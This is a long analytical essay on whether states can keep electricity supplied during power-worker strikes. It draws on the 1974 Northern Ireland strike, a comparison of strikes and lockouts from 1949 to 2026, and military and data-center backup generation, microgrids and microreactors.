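John Hume, the commerce minister, told the Assembly on 21 May that only two stations were still working, each supplying its own half of a divided grid, and that Coolkeeragh, the one in the west, depended on a single generator with mechanical trouble. He warned that either half could collapse at any moment (Northern Ireland Assembly, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, 1974).

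The Northern Ireland Executive's *Minutes of Executive Meeting* (1974) for the same day record that about 40% of Coolkeeragh's workers, mostly Catholics, wanted to work. But Hume had heard that Ballylumford would close completely if the government let them, so the Executive couldn't freely use even the workers who turned up.

Mild weather and long days helped households. Water and sewage pumping suffered more because many sites had no standby generators, and the problem was critical by the end of the strike. Officials had approval to spend up to £100,000 on generators, but transport difficulties kept them from buying reliable ones in England.

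At midnight on 22 May the remaining manual workers walked out of Ballylumford. The engineers seem to have kept the station going for some days. Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), a socialist group's account, places the walkout nearer 27 May and says NIES told Hume then that its staff could run the plant for another 24 hours. When the UWC called for a complete shutdown, the engineers felt unable to ignore it. Senior managers had difficulty persuading them to run the machinery down gradually to avoid damaging it.

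Ministers were still considering the emergency plan. The chairman and engineering director of NIES advised that soldiers would not be enough, even with senior managers taking over technical direction. Generation might fail, distribution problems would remain, and the lines were highly vulnerable to sabotage. The Department of Commerce believed that the army had given the same advice. Ministers decided against using the troops. On 28 May the head of the Executive, Brian Faulkner, resigned and the Executive fell. The UWC called off the strike the next day, when the run-down to a total blackout was well under way.

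### Two years to train replacements

After the two-week strike, officials considered a plan for the army to fill every vital role in the power stations and on the network. The Department and NIES thought it impractical because the work took too much skill and was spread over too many places. The army wanted to investigate anyway, so NIES gave it lists of the jobs and skills. Its preliminary view was that training would take at least two years, and that the soldiers might still not be able to do the work.

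That estimate is for a complete replacement, and a partial one looked much faster. Under the 1977 plan, servicemen with technical experience would work for NIES managers and produce 450 to 550 MW, enough to meet 53% to 73% of May demand, which was 750 to 850 MW. They would need up to 12 hours to deploy and about 24 more to learn the plant, and would then raise output gradually. Planners wanted the servicemen to enter only after a complete shutdown, because both manual and technical staff had made clear they wouldn't work beside soldiers.

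PRONI's paper calls this a reasonable last resort, but warns that inexperience and poor maintenance would make a breakdown more likely the longer it went on. The army never had to try it. When loyalists called a second strike in May 1977, enough power workers stayed at work. British officials concluded in the Northern Ireland Office's *Lessons from the Strike* (1977) that the troops "could not do the job at all" without senior managers.

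The minimum load would also have prevented a ruler from powering only security sites. If the grid became unsafe below 350 MW, the government couldn't have run it just for a few barracks and police stations drawing 20 MW. It would have had to keep supplying much of the public, and so keep much of the network working.

### The oil takeover of 27 May

Troops did take over part of the oil supply. At 5 a.m. on 27 May they occupied a refinery in Belfast, oil depots in Belfast and Londonderry, and 21 filling stations. The Department had drawn up the plan on 21 May with the army, the Northern Ireland Office and two people from the oil industry. Soldiers would guard the sites and drive the tankers, while civil servants sold fuel to essential users with official coupons.

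Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, told Parliament that the army had achieved "total surprise" (Hansard (1974), the record of its debates). The staff were also surprised. Workers arriving for the 6 a.m. shift found soldiers already in the depots and refused to start. The Department then had to manage without the help it had hoped to get from the technical and clerical staff.

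Traffic was so bad that day that the army had to airlift civil servants to the refinery, where trouble with a standby generator prevented anyone from loading a tanker until late afternoon. One large government department never distributed its coupons. Stanley Orme, Rees's deputy, then decided that any motorist could buy £1 of petrol, so the restriction to essential users never took effect. At one filling station, soldiers or civil servants mixed up paraffin and petrol.

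The Department had expected 50 tankers to operate, but the army thought it had enough escorts for only 25. It later decided that half as many escorts would probably have been enough. It also seized every tanker it could find, including those the oil companies needed for their own deliveries. Workers' Liberty reports that less oil moved in the first few hours than under the UWC's permit system. According to History Ireland, Rees later implied that the whole operation had been a political gesture to the Executive.

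But the soldiers did deliver fuel. They worked through the first night, and the army later judged that it could move up to 450,000 gallons, or about 75 tanker loads, a day in a future emergency. Delays and mistakes do much less harm with oil than with electricity. Oil stays in the tank while people work out how to start a pump, and a misdirected load causes a delay, whereas a switching mistake can black out a region. Oil is also easy to supply to some customers and not others.

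| | Electricity | Gas manufacture in Belfast | Oil and petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for soldiers | Unskilled and semi-skilled station jobs | Replacing manual workers | Guarding sites, driving tankers |
| Staff the planners counted on | Supervisory engineers | Technical staff | Civil servants, with some help from depot staff |
| Did the staff cooperate? | No | No | Only the civil servants |
| Outcome | Troops never went in | Troops never went in | Deliveries, with delays and poor records |

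The takeover also made the other two problems worse. Workers at the Belfast gas plant, near the refinery, responded by stopping gas production for consumers. The UWC announced that the army would now have to supply bread and milk too, and that Ballylumford would close at midnight.

### Why the troops stayed out of the power stations

The original plan required little skill from the soldiers, who were to take orders from engineers. Their inexperience became decisive only when those engineers refused to work with them. Rees told Parliament that servicemen could maintain essential services only to a limited degree, and that in some areas this depended on cooperation from management, which "was not forthcoming".

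It isn't clear why the engineers refused. Intimidation was severe during the strike. Loyalists murdered two Catholic brothers who had kept a pub open near Ballymena. The engineers also weren't obviously on the UWC's side, since Melaugh lists power-station technicians among the groups that mostly opposed the strike in its first days. Fear could therefore explain the declaration, but so could reluctance to help break a strike or to have untrained soldiers around dangerous machinery. The Department of Commerce says only that the engineers had "various reasons" for obeying the later call to shut down.

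Many politicians blamed a lack of political will. William Whitelaw, who had led most of the negotiations before Sunningdale, thought that Wilson and Rees were less attached to the settlement than the previous government had been. The Department called the security forces "inactive or ineffective" and noted that at first they did not try to clear the roadblocks. Workers' Liberty thinks that if the army had acted in the first couple of days, it would probably have either cleared the roads or provoked violence that turned other Protestants against the strike.

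The 1977 strike gives this argument some support. That time the police kept the roads open, the Ballylumford staff kept working, and the strike failed. But the second strike also had weaker support, so policing may explain only part of its failure. Lack of political will in 1974 explains well why the government came to need replacements for the power workers, but less well why it had none once the engineers had signed.

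The army was reluctant to take over civilian work. Knox (1974), in *Stopping Ulster's clock*, reported that senior officers had advised against it, though not out of sympathy for the strikers. Workers Solidarity Movement's *When British army chiefs refused to obey orders* (1994), an anarchist group's account, suggests a mutiny, but that does not fit well with what the army did. It assembled the power-station troops faster than the plan required, was ready to send them in if ministers ordered it, and carried out an oil operation that it had opposed in principle. Wilson denied that the forces' anxieties had reversed any decision by ministers (Hansard, 4 June). He had an obvious reason to say so, but the oil takeover supports his denial.

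The lines were so vulnerable that the plan might have failed even if the engineers had stayed. Northern Ireland Executive minutes for 23 May mention an estimate that intervention would take 30,000 troops, but not what they would all do. The 1977 planners wrote that one or two knowledgeable people could easily cause a temporary power failure by tripping machines. Nobody found out in 1974 whether soldiers could protect the network, because they never had a power station to connect to it.

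The engineers' refusal therefore seems to have been the main obstacle, with sabotage the next one waiting behind it.

### How far the case applies today

Britain had a professional army, time to prepare and a small grid to run, and it still couldn't replace the power workers during the strike. A state with soldiers therefore can't always keep the power on. This one case doesn't show how often such plans fail, or what a more brutal government could do, since Britain didn't arrest the engineers or force them to work. The strikers also had armed groups on their side and wide support among the Protestant majority, advantages that many energy workers under an authoritarian government would lack.

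The review is candid, but the people who wrote it had helped design the oil plan and had reason to blame the army for the muddle. It doesn't give the wording of the engineers' declaration or the number who signed it. Rees's statement and the 1977 papers agree that the staff's cooperation was essential, although all of them probably relied on advice from the same NIES managers.

Some of the obstacles were specific to the 1970s. Rationing power in 1974 required people across the province to operate switches, but operators could now do much of that work from a control room using SCADA. A government would need fewer soldiers, though they would have to know the control system. Overloaded telephones were perhaps the worst problem in the oil operation, and radios and mobile networks would help as long as they had power. The two-year training estimate is also a poor guide to a modern grid, because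 simulators and AI assistants might shorten the training, while digital controls would give soldiers more to learn.

Better technology wouldn't remove the political consequences of sending troops in. In 1977 the Northern Ireland Office's overriding reason for keeping them out of the power stations was that their arrival would set off a "domino effect" in every other industry and service in the province.

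## Strikes and lockouts in power supply compared

British officials had good reason to fear that sending troops into one power station would cause strikes at others. On 12 December 1949, 1,300 manual workers at three London stations struck over pay, and soldiers and sailors moved in that night. The next day more than 1,400 men walked out of Barking, then the biggest power station in Europe, in protest at the troops. NZPA's *British Cabinet Stands Ready To Declare State Of Emergency* describes suburbs going dark and trolleybuses stopping. The government still won within a week.

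Some other governments gave way in less time than that.

| Dispute | Who stopped work | Did supervisory engineers stay? | Replacements | Power lost | Length | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1949 | 1,300 manual workers, then 1,400 more | Yes | Soldiers and sailors | About 25% short at peak | A week | Strikers |
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Manual workers | Yes, but refused to work with soldiers | None | About 60% | Two weeks | Government |
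| Queensland, 1985 | Over 1,000 line workers and others, then plant operators | Some salaried staff joined in | Returning strikers, later more contractors | Rotating cuts for two weeks | Four weeks | Strikers |
| Nigeria, November 2011 | Staff of the state power company | Senior staff's union backed the protest | None; soldiers stood guard | No figure | Three days | Neither side |
| New York, 2012 | Over 8,000 workers, in a lockout | Yes | 5,000 managers, 700 contractors | Little | 26 days | Both, the union probably more |
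| Jammu and Kashmir, 2021 | Over 20,000, from line workers to senior engineers | No | Army engineers, other utilities' staff, students | About 40% of Jammu division dark | Three days | Government |
| Nigeria, August 2022 | Transmission staff | Strikers locked out other staff | None reported | All | One day | Neither; a two-week truce |
| Four Nigerian states, October 2026 | Distribution staff | Strikers kept staff out of headquarters | None reported | All | About three days, five in one state | Company and a state governor |

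### Whether the senior staff stay

In the London strike, the people who understood the plant stayed at work. *Servicemen Take Over London Power Stations; Men on Strike* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1949) reports that draughtsmen, accountants and technicians volunteered to keep the stations going until the servicemen arrived. Engineers then supervised the servicemen, an arrangement that planners in Northern Ireland later wanted but couldn't get. On the third day, a junior minister told Parliament that generation was at 30–35%, apparently of the four stations' normal output, and would improve as the servicemen learned the work. The minister still expected a shortage of about 25% at peak hours (Hansard, 1949).

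Delegates from London's 24 power stations threatened to refuse "black current", meaning electricity from the stations that troops were running. But the strike never spread beyond four stations. On 15 December the strikers voted to return once the servicemen left, according to Hansard. Then men at three stations objected to a notice that everyone must go back "entirely unconditionally". The labor minister, George Isaacs, told Parliament that nobody had promised the strikers anything, Hansard records.

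In July 2012, Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), the utility that serves New York City, locked out over 8,000 workers, most of its regular workforce, for 26 days when their contract expired. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *When Labor's Locked Out* (2012) calls it the largest lockout in the state's history. About 5,000 managers ran the system, which had 3.2 million customers, according to QNS's *Storms, gov help unplug Con Edison labor dispute* (2012). CityLand's *Praise for Con Edison and the Utility Workers Union* credits the company's preparation with keeping the power on.

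The lockout also let managers take over the work of 8,000 people on a date the company had chosen and planned for, rather than within hours of a surprise walkout. The union had declined to promise notice before a strike, and Con Edison (2012) argued that customers shouldn't have to live with the threat of a sudden one.

Running the grid this way was hard on the managers. Labor Notes, a pro-union magazine, reported that 2,500 supervisors and over 700 contractors were working in the field and that 12 managers had suffered serious injuries. If all 12 were field supervisors, about one in 200 of those supervisors was seriously injured in less than four weeks, an annual rate of roughly 7%. A Con Edison vice president, however, told state legislators that the company had never been safer.

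The managers were least prepared for storm repairs. When forecasters predicted severe storms for 26 July, Governor Andrew Cuomo pressed both sides to settle. The necessary staff returned at once, before the two sides had finished a full contract, according to WNYC's *Con Ed, Union Strike Deal to End Lockout*. So a utility can get through a quiet month with experienced managers and a few hundred contractors, but neither the governor nor the company wanted to rely on them to repair thousands of broken lines.

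The union may not have lost. *Union agrees to Con Ed demands to end lockout in New York* (Guelpa, 2012) reported that the union made major concessions, but it appeared on a socialist website hostile to the union's leaders, before most of the terms were public. CityLand called the contract fair to the members.

In Jammu and Kashmir, a territory in northern India, senior engineers joined line workers in a strike that began late on 17 December 2021. Over 20,000 employees stopped work, mainly to block a joint venture that would have given a national company a half share in the territory's transmission network. The Tribune's *Blackout in region as agitating power staff refuse to relent* reports that the strikers refused to repair anything except lines that fed hospitals.

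The administration replaced the strikers with army engineers and staff from national power companies. Daily Excelsior's *Agreement reached between Admn, Unions at midnight* reports that teachers and students from technical schools also helped, and that police repaired lines in some places. Officials said on the third evening that these crews had restored 132 of 153 failed feeders in the Jammu region. (A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to a district.) But a spokesman also said that 384 of the region's 1,096 local feeders, or 35%, were still faulty. The two counts are inconsistent, and each side had reasons to slant its figures. India's power minister called the impact minor and put it at only 15–20% in Jammu, according to The Quint, while Daily Excelsior's *Power Restored In 90 Percent Areas Of Jammu Division* reports that 40% of the division was affected at the worst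 point.

The administration accepted the strikers' four main demands that night. By the next evening the regular staff had restored supply almost everywhere, according to an engineers' federation quoted in Daily Excelsior's *Power restored to all areas*. The federation supported the strike, so it had reason to stress how quickly its members worked. Still, the substitutes had made some progress in two days, and might have restored most of the network in another week if the weather had been mild and little else had broken. Neither condition held. Srinagar was at −6°C, and crowds were already protesting in the dark.

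Queensland fits the pattern less well. In February 1985 over 1,000 employees of the electricity board in the state's southeast, many of them line workers, went on strike over the use of contractors. Power station operators, including some salaried staff, cut output in support. Rotating power cuts lasted two weeks, and one estimate put the cost to the economy at $1 billion. The government dismissed the strikers after five days and won the dispute despite the power cuts.

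One likely reason is that the two groups involved had different leverage. The plant operators caused most of the blackout, but the grievance was that of the dismissed line workers. Once the operators restored output, the line workers had little left to bargain with, because contractors could do their jobs. Their union ordered them back to work in early March, and its emergency funds soon ran out. Some continued the dispute until October without cutting anyone's power.

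### Walking away and switching off

A walkout leaves the automatic equipment running, so supply fails gradually. Hussain writes in *Short Circuit* that Jammu and Kashmir's two main cities had no major outages at first, and that people began protesting in the streets about 24 hours into the strike. Feeders failed one at a time under the winter load, and nobody repaired them.

Strikers who shut equipment down on their way out can black out a country the same day. On 17 August 2022, employees of Nigeria's national transmission company struck over payments to retired workers and other grievances. Leadership's *Electricity workers call off strike after shutting down national grid* and Daily Trust (2022) give these readings:

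| Time | Output (MW) |
|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | 4,149 |
| 10 a.m. | 2,600 |
| Noon | 1,246 |
| 1 p.m. | 762 |
| 3 p.m. | 939 |
| 4 p.m. | 0 |

Nigeria's grid took ten hours to collapse, less than half the 24 hours that SDStaff Una guessed for North America with nobody at work. But the two cases are only loosely comparable, because Nigeria's grid had already collapsed several times that year and the strikers were actively shutting it down. They had also locked out other staff, according to Vanguard's *How electricity workers locked out staff, caused blackout; FG's 11th-hr scramble* (2022), so even people who wanted to work could do little.

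Union leaders met ministers that night and suspended the strike. By the next afternoon output was back to 3,772 MW, 91% of its level before the strike (Esiedesa, 2022, *National grid recovers to 3,700MW after shutdown*). Because the strike lasted only a day, the workers didn't need savings or a strike fund, and the government had no time to train replacements. But the workers got only a promise. DW's *Utility workers call off nationwide strike* (2022) reports that the government asked for two weeks to resolve the dispute and that the union threatened to strike again if it did nothing.

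At about 2 a.m. on 19 October 2026, members of the same union shut down the feeders of BEDC, which distributes electricity in the Nigerian states of Edo, Delta, Ekiti and Ondo. They wanted higher pay, promotions and better conditions. The company lost over 2 billion naira in two days, according to THISDAY's *We've Lost N2bn in Two Days* (2026). On 21 October, at a meeting called by the federal labor ministry, BEDC agreed to restore overtime pay immediately and settle the other issues within three weeks.

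The union then suspended the strike in three of the four states but kept the power off in Edo. The Edo government was also refusing to recognize a committee that the Nigeria Labour Congress, the national union federation, had appointed to run its branch there. The congress's president, Joe Ajaero, had led the electricity union during the 2022 shutdown. On 23 October the governor agreed to recognize the committee and pass on union dues. *Edo govt, NLC strike peace deal as Labour moves to restore electricity* (Oboh, 2026) reports that the electricity workers were expected to start restoring power as part of the deal.

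The raises BEDC granted all its staff on 6 November are weak evidence of the strike's effect, because negotiations had been under way since March. *BEDC approves salary increase for staff, implementation begins December 1* (Lucky, 2026) reports that the company's acting head also complained that the union had struck before the agreed deadline. The governor's concession is better evidence, since it came on the fifth day of a blackout and had nothing to do with electricity workers' pay. It shows that electricity workers can win a political concession from an elected official, though recognizing a union committee was a far smaller concession than giving up office would have been.

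### Soldiers who guard and soldiers who run the plant

In December 2022 South Africa sent soldiers to four coal-fired stations belonging to Eskom, the state power company, to stop theft and vandalism. TechCentral reported that Eskom was cutting 6 GW of demand at the time because its old plants kept breaking down, and the guards couldn't repair them. Any army can supply guards at short notice, since they need to know only who may enter and what not to touch, but soldiers who operate a plant need training or an engineer beside them.

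Headlines often blur the difference between guarding a power station and operating it. *Soldiers take over power stations in Nigeria* (Ahiuma-Young and Mgbakor, 2011) describes armed troops at Egbin, Sapele and many other sites on 15 November 2011, after electricity workers threatened to strike. The article does not mention soldiers operating the equipment. The power ministry said the troops were there to protect staff and installations from terrorists, which was plausible because Nigeria faced a serious threat from Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group. The workers saw the soldiers as intimidation, and there were clashes at Sapele and some other stations.

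The guards prompted a strike that they may have been meant to prevent. Staff in the Lagos area stopped work the same day and said they would return when the soldiers left. Workers in Abuja, the capital, soon joined them. After three days they agreed to go back for two weeks while the government dealt with their grievances (SweetCrudeReports, 2011). But the soldiers seem to have stayed, because *PHCN workers down tools in Abia, allege attack by soldiers* (Ahiuma-Young, 2011) reports that senior staff in Abia state stopped work in December over an alleged attack by soldiers.

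Guards are more useful to a government when some staff want to work. In August 2022, for example, soldiers at the gates might have been able to let in the employees whom the strikers had locked out. Guards can also make sabotage harder, but where all the staff have left, as in Jammu, the plant they protect isn't running.

Robots could take over much of this guard duty, since patrolling a fence is close to what security robots already do. A state with such robots could secure thousands of substations without asking soldiers to confront strikers, but it would still need people in the control rooms.

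### Laws, orders, arrests and concessions

Governments usually try to get the existing workers back before looking for replacements. Essential-service laws restrict or ban strikes in industries such as electricity, often by requiring notice or sending disputes to arbitration. If a strike breaks the law, the government can fine the union or seek a court order, but someone still has to enforce the law.

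In 2011, the Nigerian government said that electricity workers must not strike and called doing so "a heinous crime against the State" (Onwuemenyi, 2011, *Nigerian government explains deployment of soldiers to power installations*). The unions replied that nobody was on strike and, according to SweetCrudeReports, that their members were praying for God to touch the president's heart. A legal ban on strikes is hard to apply to workers who call their absence something else. The government was also promising them a 50% raise.

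British ministers were more cautious in 1949. A member of Parliament asked whether the strikers should be told they were apparently committing a criminal offense. According to Hansard, Isaacs would say only that they were in breach of contract, and added that the government couldn't force men into a settlement. The government could wait because technical staff were still working and troops were on the way.

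A compulsory work order goes further than a ban, because it requires particular people to report for duty or face punishment. Queensland's government declared a state of emergency the day after the 1985 strike began and ordered the strikers back to work. When they refused, it dismissed them, then passed laws that banned strikes and pickets by electricity workers and allowed heavy fines and the seizure of strikers' property, including their homes.

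Such penalties can deter strikes even if the government rarely imposes them. Suppose a striker has a 50% chance of winning a raise worth $20,000 in total, so that striking is worth $10,000 on average. A 10% chance of losing a $150,000 house costs $15,000 on average, which is more than the striker can expect to gain. Unlike dismissal, the threat leaves the worker available to do the job. A government can dismiss line workers if contractors can replace them. If only 50 people are qualified to run a control center, dismissing them would be foolish, but the government could still threaten to take their houses.

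Ordering operators back to work does less to ensure that they work well. An operator who returns under threat can follow every rule slowly, report sick or decline to use judgment when something unusual happens. A supervisor who knows the system might notice, but an armed soldier probably wouldn't.

Arrests are similarly limited. Arresting leaders can stop a strike that is still being planned, but it does less once thousands of people have gone home, and the leaders may be the only people who can order them back. In Nigeria, the state security service called in two leaders of the electricity union on the day soldiers arrived at the stations, but the walkout went ahead. In Queensland, police had arrested more than 200 people at rallies, including a senator, by April 1985, when the power was already back on.

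Concessions ended the strike in Jammu and Kashmir. On 20 December the territory's lieutenant governor said that power reforms wouldn't be compromised, but that night the administration agreed to all four demands, according to Hussain. It had already offered to put the joint venture on hold, but the strikers wanted the promise in writing. So it gave up little, and insiders told Hussain that the reforms had paused rather than ended. Hours before the agreement, a strong police contingent had stopped the strikers from marching through Jammu with candles. The blackout evidently hadn't kept the police from working, so the pressure on the government came from freezing residents.

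This kind of settlement suits strikers who can walk out again if the government breaks its word. Under a harsher ruler, they might return to work on a promise and lose their leaders to arrest a month later. They would do better to keep the power off until the ruler had met the demand, but that means holding out longer and leaving their neighbors without electricity.

### Disputes that never became strikes

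Eight cases are too few to show the odds of winning a power strike, and they are also a skewed sample, because disputes are most likely to become strikes when each side thinks it can win. A sensible employer settles early if workers can clearly black out a region, and workers stay on the job if the government can clearly replace or imprison them, so the easiest victories for either side leave little trace.

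A made-up example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose that in 100 disputes, the workers are clearly stronger in 40, the government is clearly stronger in 40, and the two sides are closely matched in 20. If one in ten of the lopsided disputes and all of the close ones lead to strikes, there are 28 strikes, and 20 of them (71%) come from close disputes, which make up only 20% of all disputes. A historian who counted wins among the 28 strikes might conclude that power workers and governments are evenly matched, even though one side was clearly stronger in 80 of the 100 disputes.

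Some near misses are on record. In a later dispute in Jammu, the committee that led the 2021 strike began another on a Thursday and called it off on Friday after talks that ran until 1:45 a.m. The company revoked six employees' suspensions, according to Kashmir Life's *PDD Employees Call Off Strike After JPDCL Revokes Suspensions*. Memories of 2021 may have helped bring about the settlement, and if the company had settled a day sooner, there might have been no strike to report. In March 2023, power workers in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh ended a planned 72-hour strike after 64 hours. India Infra Hub's *End To Citizen's Woes As Power Sector Employees Call Off Strike* quotes their leader citing both respect for the high court and talks with the energy minister, so it is unclear whether the law or the talks persuaded them.

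The missing cases matter most for authoritarian states. All eight disputes took place under governments that faced elections and allowed unions to organize, though some used troops or emergency powers. A government that bans independent unions and watches employees' messages could stop most strikes before anyone outside the control room heard of them. Other disputes may have ended in a quiet pay raise for the operators. Deterrence is probably the more common reason for missing cases where organizers risk long prison terms, so these eight cases likely overstate how often power workers in such a state would dare to strike. They are better evidence of what would happen to the supply if the workers did strike.

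## On-site generation and microgrids at military bases and data centers

A government that fears a power strike can give its most important sites their own generators, so that the security forces still have power if a strike cuts it off for civilians. Most military bases and data centers already have some of this equipment to protect against storms and broken machinery, which cause far more outages than strikes do.

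### From the loss of the grid to reconnection

Suppose a base draws 10 MW from the grid and has 8 MW of generators. When the grid fails, a relay opens the base's main breaker within a fraction of a second. That stops the base's generators from sending current into the public lines, where it could kill a line worker. It also stops the surrounding town's demand from overloading the generators and tripping them.

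When grid power fails, batteries immediately supply the computers and radios, which would otherwise crash. In a data center, the batteries typically last five or ten minutes. Supplying 100 MW for five minutes takes about 8.3 megawatt-hours (MWh) of storage. Meanwhile, the diesel generators start. A well-kept engine can reach full speed in about ten seconds, and a controller then synchronizes it with the others before connecting it.

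The base now has 8 MW of supply for 10 MW of demand, so the controller cuts off offices and housing until demand falls to perhaps 7 MW. The spare 1 MW matters because a small island has little spinning machinery to absorb a shock. Nobody on a national grid would notice a 500-kilowatt chiller starting up, but it adds 7% to a 7 MW load. If the engines can't increase their output quickly enough, frequency drops, the engines disconnect to prevent damage, and the whole base loses power.

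During a grid outage, the base can run islanded, with its own governors and batteries holding the frequency steady. When the grid returns, the controller matches the island's voltage, frequency and timing to the grid's before it closes the breaker, because connecting out of step can wreck a generator. It then reconnects the offices and housing.

After the first ten minutes of an outage, the site's power depends on the engines starting. A 100 MW data center with 3 MW generators needs 34 of them. If each has a 99% chance of starting, the chance that all 34 start is 0.99³⁴, or 71%. With two spares, the chance that at least 34 of the 36 start is over 99%. Spares help much less against a fault that all the engines share, such as contaminated fuel.

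### What fails when bases cut their own power

The American military tests its bases by disconnecting them from the grid. Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the military, began these exercises in 2018 and has carried them out at 33 bases, for up to 15 hours at a time. The common faults are mundane, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. Old batteries failed or ran down, and in some cases a whole communications room lost power. Some generators stopped because nobody had serviced or refueled them. Staff sometimes assumed that a generator powered their whole building when it powered only part of it. Air conditioning often had no backup supply, so computer rooms overheated and shut down, a serious weakness for a force that depends on computing.

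Routine tests had missed such problems. Gest (2025) reports in *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* that at some bases the required monthly test ran the engine for a few minutes without disconnecting the building from the grid, so nobody learned what the generator could power. Gest adds that a base can soon run out of drinking water, sewage can overflow, and communications towers can lose power.

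Recent exercises still reveal faults. During an eight-hour test at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in April 2026, crews had to get a generator back online (Steber (2026), *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start*). In the same month, Camp Humphreys in South Korea cut power to selected facilities, and some people had to move elsewhere to keep working (Nagan (2026), *No power, no problem*). Most of these accounts come from the military's own press offices, which tend to stress that a base coped, so the faults they admit are probably the most reliable part of them.

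Bases' outage exercises are much shorter than the outages they are supposed to survive. Department of Defense policy requires bases to have enough energy to sustain critical missions through at least 14 days of disruption. Most Air Force exercises last 12 hours or less. The longest, at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia in March 2025, lasted 24 hours. F-22 fighters took off about eight hours in, so the base could still do an important part of its job. Crews also had time to carry out their plan for refueling the generators, which *Powering Through the Dark* (Broughton, 2025) calls rare in these exercises.

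The U.S. Code requires each military department to run at least five such exercises a year through fiscal year 2032, none of them longer than five days. Even a five-day exercise would cover only about a third of the 14 days, and fuel and spare parts are most likely to run short in the second week. A base that lasted 14 days could have outlasted the power cuts in all eight disputes from London in 1949 to Nigeria in 2026, though only barely in Northern Ireland and Queensland.

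### Diesel by the tanker load

Most backup generators burn diesel, which is easy to store on site. A gallon contains about 40 kWh of heat, and a large generator turns 35% to 40% of that into electricity, or 14 to 16 kWh. That works out at 0.06 to 0.07 gallons per kWh, so 0.07 is a reasonable and slightly cautious rate:

gallons per day = load in kilowatts × 24 × 0.07

An American road tanker holds about 9,000 gallons.

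| Site | Gallons a day | Tanker loads a day | Gallons for 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 10 MW | 16,800 | 2 | 235,000 |
| Data center, 100 MW | 168,000 | 19 | 2.35 million |

The base could keep its 14-day supply in a single tank 45 feet across and 20 feet high. The data center would need ten tanks that size. Data centers usually keep only one to three days of diesel and contract for deliveries. Charging 10,000 ground robots would take about 2,800 gallons of diesel a day, less than a third of a tanker load.

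One driver making three deliveries a day could supply the base, and seven could supply the data center. Soldiers can do this work. After 1974, the army in Northern Ireland thought it could move 450,000 imperial gallons of fuel a day, which would be enough for three 100 MW data centers. Refinery and depot staff would be harder to replace, although a government that saw a strike coming could fill its tanks first.

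A data center's owner can also make the fuel last longer by pausing AI training or other customers' jobs, whereas a military base can't switch off its water pumps for long. If security computing and its cooling needed only 10 of the data center's 100 MW, a two-day fuel supply would last 20 days.

Running engines for weeks takes maintenance as well as fuel. Standby engines typically need fresh oil and filters after a few hundred hours, and 14 days of continuous running is 336 hours. A 100 MW site with 36 engines would need somebody to service about three of them a day, with one fewer engine in reserve during each service. The work is not difficult for a good diesel mechanic, and armies have many of them.

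### Microgrids on army bases

If each building relies only on its own generator, it loses power when that generator fails, even if the building next door has power to spare. A microgrid connects the buildings so that any generator, solar panel or battery can supply any of them. In 2022 the US Army announced plans for a microgrid at each of its 130 bases by 2035. The Army still had that goal in April 2026, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *‘Bliss’ful Resilience* (2026).

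In April 2025 an Army official said the Army had 32 microgrids in operation, 27 under construction and 58 in design (Defense One, 2025). Giving 130 bases even one each would require about nine more a year, and the Army has averaged fewer than three a year since the first one opened in 2013. The number under construction suggests that the pace is rising. But the Army's counts don't rise steadily. U.S. Army's *Army boosts installation resilience, combat readiness by investing in new energy technologies* lists 28 in operation, while U.S. Army's *Ongoing Army energy efforts enhance resiliency, benefit community*, apparently a later article, lists 21. Perhaps the Army changed its definition.

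A base with a microgrid can still lose most of its power in a blackout. In May 2026, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin opened a $1.4 million microgrid that serves critical facilities near its main gate (Sturkol, 2026, *Fort McCoy opens new microgrid to strengthen energy resilience at Main Gate*). The new microgrid at Fort Bliss in Texas is far larger, with 15 MW of generation and other local supply and 8 MW of batteries. It covers 142 buildings, but only about 40% of the base's critical facilities.

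How long a microgrid can run also depends on how much it has to power. According to Microgrid Knowledge's *Leading the Charge*, the microgrid at Fort Hunter Liggett in California can keep the base operating for up to 14 days with solar panels, a 5 MWh battery and no diesel generators. But 5 MWh supplies only about 360 kilowatts through a 14-hour winter night, so the base must either use very little power or switch off most of its equipment. The same battery would run a 10 MW base for half an hour. A microgrid planned for Fort Buchanan in Puerto Rico has the same battery size and 14-day target, but Microgrid Knowledge reports that the plan also includes wind turbines and four diesel generators.

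Fuller coverage is expensive. The military's 2026 budget documents list 14 energy resilience projects totaling $684 million, an average of about $49 million each. The total includes $124 million for generation and a microgrid at one Space Force station on Cape Cod (Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* (2025)).

Civilians operate much of this equipment. New Mexico Gas Company, a utility, will run the Fort Bliss microgrid. The Army also wants private partners to finance, build and operate power plants at seven eastern bases. These plants would normally supply the public grid, but during an outage they would give each base at least 14 days of critical power, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. The exercises also need civilian help. Gest reports that private utilities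 often volunteer to disconnect and reconnect the power in the middle of the night.

A strike by utility or contract workers could therefore disrupt a base's own power supply. Generator specialists in the Army's 249th Engineer Battalion could take over at some sites, but one battalion couldn't staff 130 bases, and its soldiers would need time to learn each system. Jean Sack, who leads the Lincoln Laboratory exercises, says that microgrids are highly customized and complicated to operate. The laboratory wants to design a standard one, which would make the civilian operators easier to replace.

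### Microreactors

A small reactor could run a base for years without a fuel delivery. In August 2026 the Army selected five companies to build microreactors, initially at Fort Bragg, Fort Campbell, Fort Hood, Fort Benning and Fort Drum. It will pay them up to $2.2 billion over fiscal years 2027 to 2031 as they reach technical milestones. With the companies' own investment added, the Army expects more than 20 reactors at bases across the armed forces. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026) gives September 2028 as the target for the first reactor and says the companies will own and operate them. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, wants bases to operate "without relying on potentially vulnerable external grids".

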